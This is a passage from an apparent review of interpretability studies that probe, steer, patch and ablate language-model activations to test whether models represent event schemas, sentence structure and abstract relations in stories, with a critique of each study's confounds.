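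The result for the next event could also have more than one explanation. The hidden state may encode the kind of event that comes next, or it may encode only the next few words. If it favors an opening quotation mark, somebody is about to speak, and a social event is more likely. Events are only 344 characters apart on average, so the next words are often a good guide to the next event. To test this, researchers could add a text-only predictor that also receives the model's probabilities for the next few words. They could also run a different model on the same stories. If its hidden states predicted the next event equally well, the advantage would not come from plans specific to the model that wrote the stories.

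Even a perfect probe for these labels would not identify an event schema, because different schemas can have the same sequence of labels. Buying food, eating it and smiling would be labeled as a world-state event, perhaps a second world-state event, and then an internal event. Repairing a bicycle, riding it home and feeling proud would be labeled the same way.

### Steering toward social events

The researchers then used a probe to change the stories. They took the weights of OLMo's probe for social events, converted them to a direction v of length one in the model's own units, and added it to the hidden state h at layer 27:

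h → h + αv.

They did this at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model generated after it. In other runs they subtracted the direction, or added a random direction of the same length. They set α to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 times the standard deviation of the hidden states along v. They generated 100 stories for each condition and had GPT-6 Sol label the events without telling it which condition a story came from.

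At strength 16, adding the direction raised the average share of social events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24 points. At strength 32, the changes were +26 and −33 points. The random direction lowered the share by 7 to 8 points at these strengths, so the increases can't be a general effect of disturbing the model. The number of social events also changed. At strength 16, stories averaged 4.6 social events with the direction added, 1.4 with it subtracted and 3.6 without steering.

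This is evidence that the direction can affect which events OLMo writes. But changes of a normal size, at strengths 1 and 2, made only small differences that were not significant. Both directions worked only when the change was at least 16 times the usual variation. A change that large puts the hidden states well outside their ordinary range, so its effect is weak evidence of what the direction does without intervention.

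The direction wasn't specific to social events either. Adding it at strength 16 lowered the share of internal events by 7 points and the share of world-state events by 10. These shares don't have to fall when social events increase, since one event can have several labels. When the direction was added at strength 32, seven of the 100 stories had no events.

Gemma didn't respond to steering the same way, although probes predicted social events about as well for Gemma as for OLMo. At strength 8, both adding and subtracting the direction reduced the share of social events. Most of the texts degenerated at that strength, and all of them did at strengths 16 and 32. A direction that predicts a property well therefore may not control it.

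The steering began before the first word and continued throughout, so it could have changed the story's premise. A story about two feuding families will have more social events than one about a lone diver, even if the model continues both in its usual way. A more informative test would add the direction only at the end of one event, then check whether the next event changed more than later ones. The paper acknowledges that its experiment doesn't establish such an effect.

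### Time, place, cause and character in a novel

Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, looked for story elements at the level of single words. They labeled 5,088 words and short phrases in the first five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice* as time, space, causality, character or "others". A linear probe on the last layer of BERT chose the right label 94% of the time. The same kind of probe got 47% when it was given random numbers instead of the hidden states.

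The random baseline makes the result look stronger than it is. The label "others" applies to 70.1% of the words, so always answering "others" would score much higher than the random probe's 47%. The random probe did worse because the researchers made it give extra weight to rare labels.

Each occurrence of a word also received its own random numbers, so a probe on these numbers couldn't even learn that "Bennet" is always a character. The real probe could, because the researchers split the words at random between training and testing, and the same names and pronouns could appear in both. A control task with arbitrary labels would have measured how much of the 94% comes from recognizing words.

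Word classes are another confound. Pronouns make up 59.9% of the character words and proper nouns 18.9%, while prepositions and similar words make up 43.1% of the space words. Bei and colleagues point out that their labeling rules partly created these links. They recommend comparing the probe with a classifier that uses only word classes, but leave this to future work.

Causality is the label closest to event structure, but only 25 of the labeled words have it, including 11 instances of "for" and six of "therefore". The probe found six of the eight in the test set but also labeled six other words as causality. It distinguished some causal uses of "for" from other uses, which requires context. But detecting the word "because" is much less than representing that one event caused another, since stories often leave causes unstated.

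The researchers also grouped the hidden states by similarity without using the labels. Agreement between the groups and the labels was 0.081, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that these four elements are not the main way BERT's hidden states organize the words of a story. The result is compatible with the probe's accuracy, since a probe can find a small difference that contributes little to overall similarity.

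### Detecting contradictions

*Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (De Langis, Öncel et al., 2025) used 25 pairs of much more closely matched stories, 18 of them from research on human readers. The two versions of each story have the same introduction, target sentence and ending. An earlier passage conflicts with the target sentence in one version but not in the other. In one conflicting version, Mary is a vegetarian but later orders a cheeseburger. In another, Tim puts on old jeans for a formal restaurant.

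Linear probes on the hidden states at the end of the target sentence identified the incoherent stories with 80.0% to 95.8% accuracy across six models. Both versions of a story share that sentence, so its wording can't explain the result. The story's topic can't explain it either, because the researchers kept both versions of a story out of training when they tested on either one. For example, they tested a probe on the story about Mary's lunch after training it on the one about Tim's jeans and other unrelated stories.

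The earlier passages do differ, though. If those in the incoherent versions tend to describe strict habits or rules, a probe could detect this without detecting any conflict. De Langis and colleagues probed only at the end of the target sentence and the end of the story. Probing just before the target sentence would be a useful control, because the conflict hasn't appeared yet. A probe that could already separate the versions there would be detecting differences between the earlier passages.

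A more general problem is that contradictions are surprising. All the models gave the target sentence a lower probability in the incoherent version. For Llama 3.1 8B, this difference alone separated coherent from incoherent stories with 88.0% accuracy, compared with 85.0% for the probe. The researchers acknowledge that their probes may be detecting unexpectedness. Their stories include no events that are surprising but coherent, such as the sailor finding a pearl in his noodles. The same problem affects any schema test that uses shuffled stories as controls, since events in the wrong order are also unexpected.

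By the end of the story, the probes' accuracy was only 60.0% to 81.7%. The models may have lost the information, or they may have kept it at the target sentence, where later tokens could still use it. A probe on the last token can't distinguish these possibilities.

The researchers also asked the models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7. Llama 3.1 70B gave the coherent versions an average of 6.47 and the incoherent ones 4.61. Qwen2.5 7B gave them 6.63 and 6.61, although the probe on its hidden states was 80.0% accurate at the target sentence. Information that a probe can decode may therefore have almost no effect on a model's answer, even to a question about that property.

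The probes also did better when an event clashed with its setting than when someone acted out of character. People read the target sentences at similar speeds in both kinds of story. The researchers suggest that the models rely more on general knowledge, such as what people wear to formal restaurants, than on facts that only the story provides. An event schema is general knowledge, so a probe might detect violations of a familiar script more easily than those of a sequence set up by the story.

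### Analogous stories and lookalikes

Story analogies test structure more directly, because the correct match has similar events but different content, while the wrong one has similar content but different events. For example, a story about missing a train but meeting a dear friend is analogous to one about being injured but coming back stronger. An analogy can be looser than a shared event schema, since it may only require that something good follows from something bad.

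Early language models did worse than people on such tests. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) used stories from experiments by the psychologist Dedre Gentner and colleagues, in which the better match for a story is the one with the same causal links between events. College students clearly outperformed GPT-3. *StoryAnalogy* (Cheng, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) collected 24,000 pairs of stories with human ratings of their similarity. On multiple-choice questions made from these pairs, ChatGPT got about 30% right and people over 85%.

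Later models do better on some tests. In *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025), the larger models came close to a perfect score on 18 problems when prompted to write themselves hints first. The study also compared the stories' BERT encodings, but the results did not match which problems people found easy or hard.

*The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) looked at what happens inside the models. It used 360 questions from the StoryAnalogy collection, each with a source story, an analogous story and a distractor that shares many nouns with the source. To get a question right, a model had to choose the analogous story in both orders of the two options. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct answered 197 questions correctly, Gemma-2-9B-it 219 and Llama-2-13b-chat 150.

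The researchers then trained linear probes on each attention head's output at the last token to tell whether a source story was paired with its analogous story or its distractor. The probes averaged 82.9% accuracy in layers 20 to 30 of Qwen. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model separates analogical structure from similarity of wording.

The design doesn't justify this conclusion. The distractors share many nouns with the source and the analogous stories share few, so a probe could succeed just by detecting repeated nouns. A baseline that labels a pair analogous when it shares few nouns might do very well, but the paper doesn't report one. The researchers also left out the two randomly chosen stories that the original questions included. These would have been a useful control, because a random story usually shares few nouns with the source but isn't analogous to it.

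### Measuring how well two stories align

Lee and colleagues also developed a measure, the mutual alignment score, that doesn't require a probe. It compares the hidden states of every token in the source with those of every token in another story. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is highest when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Two tokens match if each is the other's most similar token. The score is

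alignment = number of mutual matches / number of tokens in the shorter story.

Suppose the source is "Maya buys roll" and the other story is "Sailor orders noodles", with these invented similarities:

| | Sailor | orders | noodles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| buys | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| roll | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

"Maya" and "Sailor" are each other's best match, and so are "buys" and "orders". The best match for "roll" is "noodles", but "noodles" is closer to "buys" than to "roll", so this pair doesn't count. The score is 2/3, or 0.67.

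For each question, the researchers subtracted the distractor's score from the analogous story's score. When the model answered correctly, the analogous story scored higher across the layers, with the largest difference in the middle ones. When the model answered wrongly, the distractor scored higher in most layers, and the analogous story scored only slightly higher in the middle ones. Alignment therefore partly predicts whether a model will find the analogy.

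This is better evidence than the probe. Repeated nouns should give the distractor an advantage, because two occurrences of the same word tend to have similar hidden states, but the analogous story still did better. In one example, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs", pairs that few people would call similar outside the analogy.

But the score measures word-by-word correspondence regardless of where the matching words are, so it doesn't directly measure whether the events come in the same order. Similar sentence forms could also raise the score, since nouns might match nouns and verbs might match verbs. The researchers didn't change the alignment to see whether the answers changed. Some analogies may be closer than others, which would both raise their scores and make them easier to recognize.

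### A story's emotions as a path

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B short stories written by a language model. After each sentence, they asked it how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening and disgusting the story was, from 0 to 10. They averaged the possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, and divided by 10, so a probability of one half each for 2 and 4 gave a rating of 0.3. In one story, a boy called Samuel finds a lantern, falls into a hole, discovers some frightened creatures in a cave and frees them. The happiness rating dropped when Samuel fell into the hole and recovered when he freed the creatures.

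In a separate run, the model read the stories without any question, and linear probes predicted the ratings from the hidden state at the end of each sentence. On stories not used to train the probes, the typical error was 0.09, or about one point on the original scale. The hidden states therefore contain information about emotion even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

To draw the path, the researchers took the highest-rated sentences for each emotion and used an algorithm called UMAP to arrange them on a map that keeps similar points close together. They made one map from the six ratings and another from the hidden states. Then they placed each sentence of a story on the map and joined the points in story order, without fitting the path itself.

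The two maps were similar. The researchers calculated the distance between every pair of emotions on each map, and the two sets of distances had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That correlation is based on only 15 pairs, because there were six emotions. For an arbitrary collection of concepts that included animals and magic, the correlation was lower, at 0.71, but the probes' typical error was 0.11, not much worse than for emotions.

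*Meandering on Manifolds*, Goodfire's summary of the research it published, describes the path as reflecting the model's evolving sense of what kind of story it is reading. But the path doesn't identify the story's event schema. A story in which a woman loses her job and finds a better one could take the same path as Samuel's, from happy to sad and back. The bakery and market stories follow the same schema but could take different paths, because Maya grins and the sailor grimaces.

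The paths look fairly smooth, as expected, because each point represents the whole story so far and neighboring points differ by only one sentence. Bigelow and colleagues report that the map of hidden states also reflects how far a story has progressed. This could be useful for a schema, which requires a model to track its place in a sequence, but it may only reflect how many sentences the model has read.

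The researchers changed the hidden states, which shifted the model's emotion ratings as intended. Steering toward sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness, and the effects on other emotions tended to follow the distances on the map. This supports the claim that the model uses these directions when it judges a story's emotions. The experiment measured answers to questions, so it doesn't show whether the same directions affect which event the model would write next.

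### New topics and new wording

All five studies tested their measures on some new material, but it differed from the training material to very different degrees.

| Study | What the researchers decoded | What was new in the test | Does it survive a change of topic and wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* | Type of coming event | Other stories by the same model from the same prompt | Probably, but no test separated topics |
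| Bei and colleagues | Story role of a word | Other words from the same five chapters | Not tested |
| De Langis and colleagues | Contradiction | Stories with different characters and situations | Yes, though it may be surprise |
| Lee and colleagues | Analogy | Other pairs of stories | Unclear, because shared nouns predict the answer |
| Bigelow and colleagues | Emotion ratings | Other stories from the same collection | Probably, but emotional words may explain it |

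The contradiction study has the clearest evidence that one pattern works across unrelated stories, but researchers can't yet say what the pattern represents. De Langis and colleagues trained separate probes for conflicts with a setting, such as Tim's jeans, and conflicts with a character, such as Mary's cheeseburger. This shows how well each probe works but not whether the two have anything in common. Researchers could learn more by training a probe only on setting conflicts and testing it only on character conflicts.

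The lookahead study comes closest to testing for the order of events, and its 2,000 stories are enough for a stricter test. Researchers could train both the probes and the text-only predictors on stories about families and villages, then test both on stories about ships and space travel. If the probes still predicted better on the new subjects, vocabulary would be a much less likely explanation. To find out whether the probes respond to an event schema, the researchers would also need labels for specific steps, such as paying and eating, in stories where either could sensibly come next.

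## Changing internal patterns for sentence structure and abstract relations

To find out whether a model uses a pattern, researchers have to change the model's activity. In activation patching, a common method, a researcher runs the model on a source text and stores its hidden states. She then runs it on a base text and replaces the hidden state at a chosen layer and token with a stored one. The later layers then compute as usual. If the output shifts toward the one expected for the source text, those layers must use something in the stored state. Wu and colleagues use a version of this method to graft word chunks, replacing the activity of only selected neurons.

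Patching can also test reuse if the two texts have different wording, and success is then stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy. A probe can score well even if the model has unrelated patterns for buying bread and buying noodles. If the patterns were unrelated, patching Maya's bread purchase into the sailor's story would probably have no effect or make the text mention bread. If the sailor instead goes on to eat his noodles, the model's later layers have treated the two purchases alike.

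A patch can still produce the expected output for reasons other than structure. A hidden state also contains information about words and topic, and it may already favor a particular next word. If the patched state favors "eats", the model may write that the sailor eats whether or not the state encodes a purchase. Researchers can guard against this by transferring only a small part of the state, or by choosing texts in which copying a word and copying a structure would lead to different outputs.

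### Swapping activity within a sentence pair

*Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues, 2023) describes an early use of patching on a related question. A situation model represents the people, things and relations that a text implies without stating them. In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", "he" refers to Paul, but if "successful" is replaced with "available", it refers to George, and a reader needs to know something about phone calls to see why.

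The researchers hid the pronoun and compared the probabilities that ALBERT, a relative of BERT, gave to the two names as replacements. They then swapped hidden states between the two versions of each sentence. In the early layers, swapping the state at the final word ("successful" or "available") strongly shifted the relative probabilities of the names. In later layers, swaps at other positions, including the names, also had an effect. Swaps between near-synonyms such as "accessible" and "available" had no significant effect.

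When the grammar alone identified the right name, as in "They tried to call George but ___ weren't", the information took a more direct route from the verb to the missing pronoun. The researchers interpret this as preliminary evidence of separate pathways for grammar and knowledge of situations. But even the largest ALBERT model got both sentences right in only 31.5% of the pairs, and the main analysis used pairs that it got right.

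Yamakoshi and colleagues leave open whether ALBERT builds a situation model. The model might use simpler associations between words, as when "was tasty" favors "pie" over "boat" in any sentence, although a further analysis made this seem unlikely. Their experiment also can't establish reuse, because the source and base sentences differed only in a word or short phrase. A test of reuse would patch activity from the sentence about Paul's failed call into a sentence about a different failure, such as a failed attempt to climb a wall.

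### From one construction to another

*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tests whether a pattern carries over between sentence forms. In "I know who the man liked", the object of "liked" is "who", which comes earlier in the sentence instead of in the usual place after the verb. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place the gap. Many theories of grammar hold that questions, relative clauses and several other constructions share this arrangement.

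The researchers paired each sentence that had a filler with a similar one that had none. The sentences in each pair call for different continuations, as the table shows.

| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler |
|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | "I know who the man liked", then a period | "I know that the man liked", then "him" |
| Question after "wonder" | "I wonder who the man liked", then a period | "I wonder if the man liked", then "him" |
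| Main question | "Who did the man like", then a question mark | "Did the man like", then "him" |
| Relative clause | "The boy who the man liked", then "was" | "The boy and the man liked", then "him" |
| Cleft | "It was the boy that the man liked", then a period | "It was clear that the man liked", then "the boy" |
| Pseudo-cleft | "Who the man liked", then "was" | "That the man liked", then "it" |
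| Topicalization | "Actually, the boy the man liked", then a period | "Actually, the man liked", then "the boy" |

Replacing a whole hidden state would transfer much more than the filler-gap structure. The researchers therefore used distributed alignment search, a method that looks for a single direction to transfer. If b is the hidden state for the base sentence, s the one for the source sentence and a a direction of length one, the new state is

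b + (s·a − b·a) a.

For example, let a = (0.6, 0.8), s = (1, 8) and b = (2, 1). Then s·a = 7 and b·a = 2, so we add 5 × (0.6, 0.8) to b and get (5, 5). The new state has the source's value of 7 along a and keeps the base's value at right angles to a.

The method keeps the model fixed and adjusts a direction in its activations until a change along that direction makes the model predict the source sentence's continuation, such as a period after "I know that the man liked". Because the method searches for whatever direction gives the right output, success on the construction used for training is weak evidence. Applying the same direction to constructions not used in training is a stronger test.

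Boguraev and colleagues did this with three Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They learned some directions from one construction and others from six, holding out the seventh for testing. They measured how much more likely the source's continuation became relative to the base's. Directions transferred significantly better to the held-out construction than to two control tasks at every position they tested in single-clause sentences. The three models gave similar results.

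One control task was subject-verb agreement, as in "The boy that the man liked is" and "The boys that the man liked are". The other contrasted verbs that need no object with verbs that take one, as in "ran" and "liked". The expected continuations are a period after "ran" and "him" after "liked", as in several of the filler-gap pairs. If the learned direction merely made a period more likely, it should have worked on this control too. This control is most informative at the verb, because its two sentences don't differ in any relevant way before that point.

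### What wording and frequency contribute

Transfer was weaker when one set of sentences was about people and the other about things, even when both sets used the same construction. Switching from people to things changes "who" to "what", but standard accounts of English grammar don't treat this as a change of structure. Boguraev and colleagues compare the result to the lexical boost in priming, in which a sentence primes another more strongly if the two share words.

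Shared wording may also explain some of the transfer between constructions. Five of the seven constructions use "who" as a filler, while clefts and topicalization use a noun phrase such as "the boy". Transfer at the filler and the article after it was stronger between constructions with the same type of filler. The researchers do not report this effect at the later noun or verb, so shared fillers are less likely to explain the transfer there.

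Boguraev and colleagues also estimated how common each construction is from a collection of grammatically annotated English texts. Rarer constructions tended to benefit more from directions learned on other constructions, and more common constructions tended, though only weakly, to supply directions that worked on others. The researchers suggest that frequent exposure to common constructions lets a model develop a robust way of processing them, which it then uses for similar rare ones.

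Two of the seven constructions are exceptions, which is a large share of a small sample. Relative clauses are the most frequent of the seven, but directions learned on them transferred poorly. Topicalization is rare, but it benefited little from the others. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) cites topicalization as an example of a rare construction that draws on frequent ones, which doesn't match this result. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to grammatical differences from the other constructions. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. Training models on texts with different proportions of each construction would test the role of frequency more directly.

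The directions also transferred only partly to longer sentences. The researchers applied directions learned from one clause to sentences with two clauses, such as "I know who the woman said that the man liked". Transfer was good up to the first noun, where nothing yet indicates that a second clause is coming. Transfer fell at the first verb and recovered only gradually toward the last verb, where the gap is. The model therefore doesn't seem to use quite the same pattern throughout a longer sentence.

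These results are better evidence that models use their internal patterns than the form centroids from DeepSeek-V3, because the researchers changed the models' predictions. They also show more than a match between word-class templates, since the constructions arrange their words differently. But the sentences came from templates, and the shared direction marks only the relation between a filler and its gap. It doesn't identify which of the seven constructions a sentence has.

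### Vectors that carry a relation

Function vectors represent a relation between an input and an output rather than a grammatical relation. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), by Eric Todd and colleagues, introduced them to study tasks that models learn from examples in a prompt. Given "hot, cold; up, down; fast", a model can continue with "slow" without being told to give opposites. Todd and colleagues proposed that a few attention heads produce a compact vector that represents the task.

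To find these heads, researchers shuffle the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer show a consistent relation. They replace each head's output with its output from intact prompts, one head at a time, and measure how much the probability of the right answer recovers. They combine the outputs of the heads with the largest effects into the function vector. They can then add this vector to a hidden state in a new prompt, including one without examples, and check whether the model performs the task.

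Shifting each word by a fixed amount in the space of hidden states can't fully explain the vector's effect. A shift that turned "hot" into "cold" would move "cold" further away from "hot", but the relation between opposites has to work both ways. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* concludes that part of a vector's effect may resemble such a shift but that other information in it is essential. The vector also does more than raise the scores of a set of words. Adding it at a late layer has almost no effect, which suggests that it works by triggering computation in the layers that follow.

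### Two words and a repetition

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether Llama 3.1 70B has a reusable pattern for an arrangement of tokens, like the one that ABAC and GHGJ share. Each prompt contained two complete groups of three tokens and an unfinished third:

iac, ilege, iac
ptest, yi, ptest
ks, ixe, ...

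In each complete group, the third token repeats the first, a rule known as ABA, so the answer is "ks". Other prompts used the rule ABB, in which the third token repeats the second. The researchers chose the tokens at random, so the model couldn't rely on familiar word combinations. It answered correctly 95% of the time.

Yang and colleagues propose that different attention heads carry out three steps. In the early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" turn tokens into variables. At the second "iac", one of these heads attends to the first "iac" because the tokens match. It then copies mainly the match's position within the group, rather than the token. The resulting variable, A, is much the same for "iac" and "ptest".

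In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" continue the pattern. At the end of the prompt, they attend to the third position in the two complete groups, where the variable was A, and predict A again. In later layers, "retrieval heads" turn the variable back into a token. They attend to the token in the role of A in the unfinished group, "ks", and raise its score.

To test the first step, the researchers built a second prompt with the same tokens in a different order:

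ilege, iac, iac
yi, ptest, ptest
ixe, ks, ...

This prompt follows ABB, but its answer is also "ks". The third tokens of its complete groups are still "iac" and "ptest", but they now have the role of B. The researchers patched activity at these tokens from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If the activity encodes the role, the model should treat "ks, ixe" as the start of an ABB group and favor "ixe". Copying an answer can't explain this shift, because "ixe" isn't the answer to either prompt.

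Their measure of the effect is

effect = (score of "ixe" − score of "ks" after patching) − (score of "ixe" − score of "ks" before patching).

For example, if "ks" falls from 14 to 12.5 and "ixe" rises from 11 to 12, the effect is −0.5 − (−3) = 2.5. The model has moved toward "ixe", but "ks" still scores higher. A positive effect therefore means that the patch pushed the model in the predicted direction, whether or not the answer changed.

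Patching had the predicted effect at the third tokens in the early layers and at the end of the prompt in the middle layers. To find the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule and swapped only the two tokens in the unfinished group. Patching then had an effect at the end of the prompt in later layers. Changing roles and changing tokens therefore had effects at different stages, as the three-step account predicts.

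The researchers also removed heads one after another, starting with those that had the largest effects. For each of the three types, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. As a control, they removed heads with small effects from the same layers, and the probability fell to zero only after they had removed almost all of the model's heads.

Further evidence of reuse comes from a classifier trained to tell ABA from ABB using the heads' outputs. It was more than 98% accurate on prompts with completely different tokens, for both the abstraction and induction heads. But the outputs retained some information about the particular tokens. Yang and colleagues conclude that part of each output encodes the variable abstractly, and leave open whether the model processes symbols exactly or only approximately.

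They found all three types of head in versions of Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. The evidence was less clear in GPT-2, which also did poorly on the task.

### How general the vectors are

The induction heads were largely the same heads that produce function vectors, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.86 across the model's heads. A function vector for ABA may therefore encode which variable comes next without specifying the token that fills it.

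In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel tested whether such vectors work without examples. A prompt containing only "ks, ixe" doesn't show which rule to follow. Adding a scaled-up function vector raised accuracy on these prompts to as much as 86%. Patching in activity from prompts with more examples raised it from 1% to 56%. But the vector needed an intact retrieval stage, so it supplies the rule and relies on that stage to apply it.

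Models may use a similar procedure for different relations without using the same heads. Yang and colleagues found the same three steps in analogies between letter strings, such as those using alphabetical order, and in verbal analogies using synonyms or opposites. Heads that mattered for ABA also tended to matter for letter strings, but the correlations involving verbal analogies were low or negative, including those between synonyms and opposites.

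A vector for opposites taken from lists of word pairs would also have to work in ordinary sentences and multiple-choice questions to show that it encodes the relation itself. If it worked only in lists, it might encode only how to continue a list of opposites.

### When models learn a role instead of a habit

A model can apply a rule correctly without having a reusable pattern for it. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, showed this by training small models from scratch on ABA and ABB. They averaged the hidden states at the third token of the example group, separately for each rule. This is much like computing a form centroid, but they then used the averages to change the model's answers. In an ABA prompt they replaced the hidden state z with

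z − (average for ABA) + (average for ABB).

The token-specific part of z stays in place and only the role changes. Li and Webb made this change at every layer and counted how often the model gave exactly the answer the other rule required, which is a stricter criterion than a shift in scores.

The flip rate depended heavily on the variety of the training data. It was close to 0% with 200 training examples and reached 100% with 100,000. Models trained on only 200 examples also failed on new prompts, so their low flip rate is unsurprising. A more informative comparison varied whether tokens had fixed roles. The flip rate was 98% when any token could be A or B, but near 0% when half the tokens were always A and the other half always B. Models trained with fixed roles were still almost perfectly accurate on new prompts of the same kind, but they had apparently learned which tokens go with which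 role.

More rules could make up for a small vocabulary. With 100 tokens, the flip rate by the time the model had learned the task was 5% for two rules and 95% for ten. Networks without any attention heads also reached a 100% flip rate when the data were varied enough, so reusable roles don't depend on the mechanism that Yang and colleagues describe. Even the small transformers developed only that mechanism's abstraction heads and applied the rule in another way.

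The same could happen with stories. If menus always appear with ordering and coins with paying, a model can predict the next event from these associations, so accurate predictions would not show that it has an event schema. Real stories vary much more than Li and Webb's most restricted training sets, which should make a model more likely to learn a reusable pattern, but that pattern might not cover whole sequences of events.

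### Are these schemas?

ABA fits the basic definition of a schema because it has slots in a fixed order that any token can fill. But a token counts as A only because it appears twice, and event schemas rarely depend on such repetition. To recognize that the sailor "buys noodles with his last coins" and Maya "pays for a cheese roll", a model has to identify both as purchases from their meaning rather than by matching tokens. Verbal analogies do depend on meaning, but each involves a single relation between two words.

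The ABA rule also comes from the prompt, which gives complete examples of it. A reader starting the noodle stall story has no such examples on the page and must rely on knowledge of how people buy food. The filler-gap pattern is closer to an event schema in this respect, because models learn it in training and apply it without examples. But it links two places in a sentence and does not represent the events described.

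None of these patterns is a sequence of events. Unlike a restaurant script, the ABA pattern has no causes or optional steps. A function vector for opposites has only one step, from a word to its opposite. A model could have all of them and still represent buying, eating and reacting as separate events with no shared sequence.

Yang and colleagues' method could be adapted to event order. Suppose the sailor has just paid at a stall where customers pay first, so he should eat next. In the source story, a customer has just sat down at a barber's where customers pay afterwards, so the haircut comes next. If patching transferred only the order of service and payment, the sailor's payment would mark the end of his visit, and he should walk away. Neither story leads to that continuation on its own, so a copied word or topic couldn't easily explain it.

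## Removing the components that respond to stories

Another way to intervene is ablation, which means removing part of a model's activity and checking what gets worse. Liu and colleagues used it on GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B to test whether the models rely on components that are more active in stories than in other texts.

### Choosing the components

The target was narrativity, the mean of the 1-to-5 ratings for agency, event sequencing and world building. Agency is high when a passage follows one or two central characters, event sequencing when a reader could easily put "then" between the events, and world building when the reader can imagine being there.

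The five-sentence passages came from *NarraDetect* (Piper and Bagga, 2025) and covered 18 genres, ranging from fairy tales and memoirs to contracts and scientific abstracts. Three literature students rated 394 passages by hand. A passage in which a woman visits two food shops and comes out with bags of food scored 5.0, while one about how understanding a thing means discovering how it works scored 1.2. Liu and colleagues had three language models rate another 13,530 passages and averaged the ratings. They used these passages to choose components and kept the 394 hand-rated ones for testing.

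The candidates were attention heads, neurons (here, units inside a layer rather than positions in the hidden state) and the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separately trained network that rewrites each hidden state as a few active features out of thousands. The researchers averaged each component's activity over the tokens of a passage and calculated the rank correlation between these averages and narrativity. The correlation is 1 if both put the passages in the same order and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The researchers selected every component whose correlation reached 0.5. In Llama, these were 28 heads, 4,157 neurons and 1,211 SAE features (0.1% of the features available).

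### Prediction errors on stories

To remove a set of SAE features, the researchers subtracted what the features contribute to the hidden state:

new state = old state − sum of (feature's activity × feature's direction).

They did this at every token except the first and left the rest of the hidden state unchanged. For heads and neurons, they set the output to zero. They measured how much the model's loss rose on each of the 394 passages. The loss is the average of −log P over the tokens, where P is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. If an ablation halves all these probabilities, the loss rises by log 2, or 0.69.

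The table gives the rank correlation between the added loss and narrativity. The numbers in parentheses are averages for ten random sets with the same number of components.

| Removed | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.83 (0.01) | 0.86 (0.07) | 0.84 (0.04) |
| Neurons | 0.84 (−0.04) | 0.65 (0.02) | 0.65 (0.01) |
| Attention heads | −0.01 (0.06) | 0.13 (−0.06) | 0.27 (−0.06) |

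Removing the selected features or neurons worsened predictions more when the text was more story-like, but removing random ones did not have this effect. Removing attention heads had a much weaker effect.

A correlation of 0.84 could arise mostly because the damage is greater for stories than for other texts, even if it doesn't follow finer differences in narrativity. The students' ratings cluster below 2 and above 4, so most passages are either clearly stories or clearly not. If half the passages were stories, and the damage were greater for every story than for any other text but in random order within each half, the rank correlation would still be 0.75.

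The result is also less surprising because the researchers selected features that are more active in stories. Subtracting these features removes more from stories than from contracts, so if they affect predictions at all, the predictions will probably worsen more for stories. A feature that responded only to the past tense could produce the same result if stories use the past tense more. The experiment is good evidence that the models use these features to process stories, but the features' role may have little to do with narrative.

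### Stories that turn into explanations

The researchers gave Gemma and Llama 450 pairs of prompts such as "Write a story about a teacher" and "Write an explanation about a teacher". Two other language models rated the narrativity of the texts. Removing the SAE features lowered average narrativity by 1.51 points in Gemma and 1.25 in Llama, compared with 0.39 and 0.07 for random features. Removing the selected neurons lowered it by 0.63 in Gemma and 0.53 in Llama.

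With the selected features removed, 12.7% of Gemma's texts and 14.1% of Llama's were nearly empty or very repetitive, about twice the usual rate when random features were removed. But excluding the prompts that led to such texts changed the effects by at most 0.11 points.

They also assigned each feature to the rating it correlated with most strongly and removed the three groups separately. For example, when prompted for a story about repairing a bicycle, Llama normally wrote about a narrator who swerves to avoid a car, hits a pothole and falls off. Without the agency features, it wrote that repairing a bicycle takes patience and that the first step is to identify the problem. Without the event features, it described a boy called John who has a flat tire and wants to go to the park. Without the world-building features, it still wrote a complete story about a flat tire.

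The averages over all the story prompts do not support the idea, suggested by this example, that each group controls its own part of a story. The table shows how much each rating changed.

| Features removed | Agency | Event sequencing | World building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 1,016 agency features | −2.48 | −1.96 | −1.60 |
| Gemma, 549 event features | −1.19 | −1.55 | −0.92 |
| Gemma, 964 world features | −1.10 | −1.17 | −0.77 |
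| Llama, 416 agency features | −2.38 | −2.02 | −1.57 |
| Llama, 414 event features | −0.99 | −1.59 | −0.91 |
| Llama, 381 world features | −0.45 | −0.64 | −0.44 |

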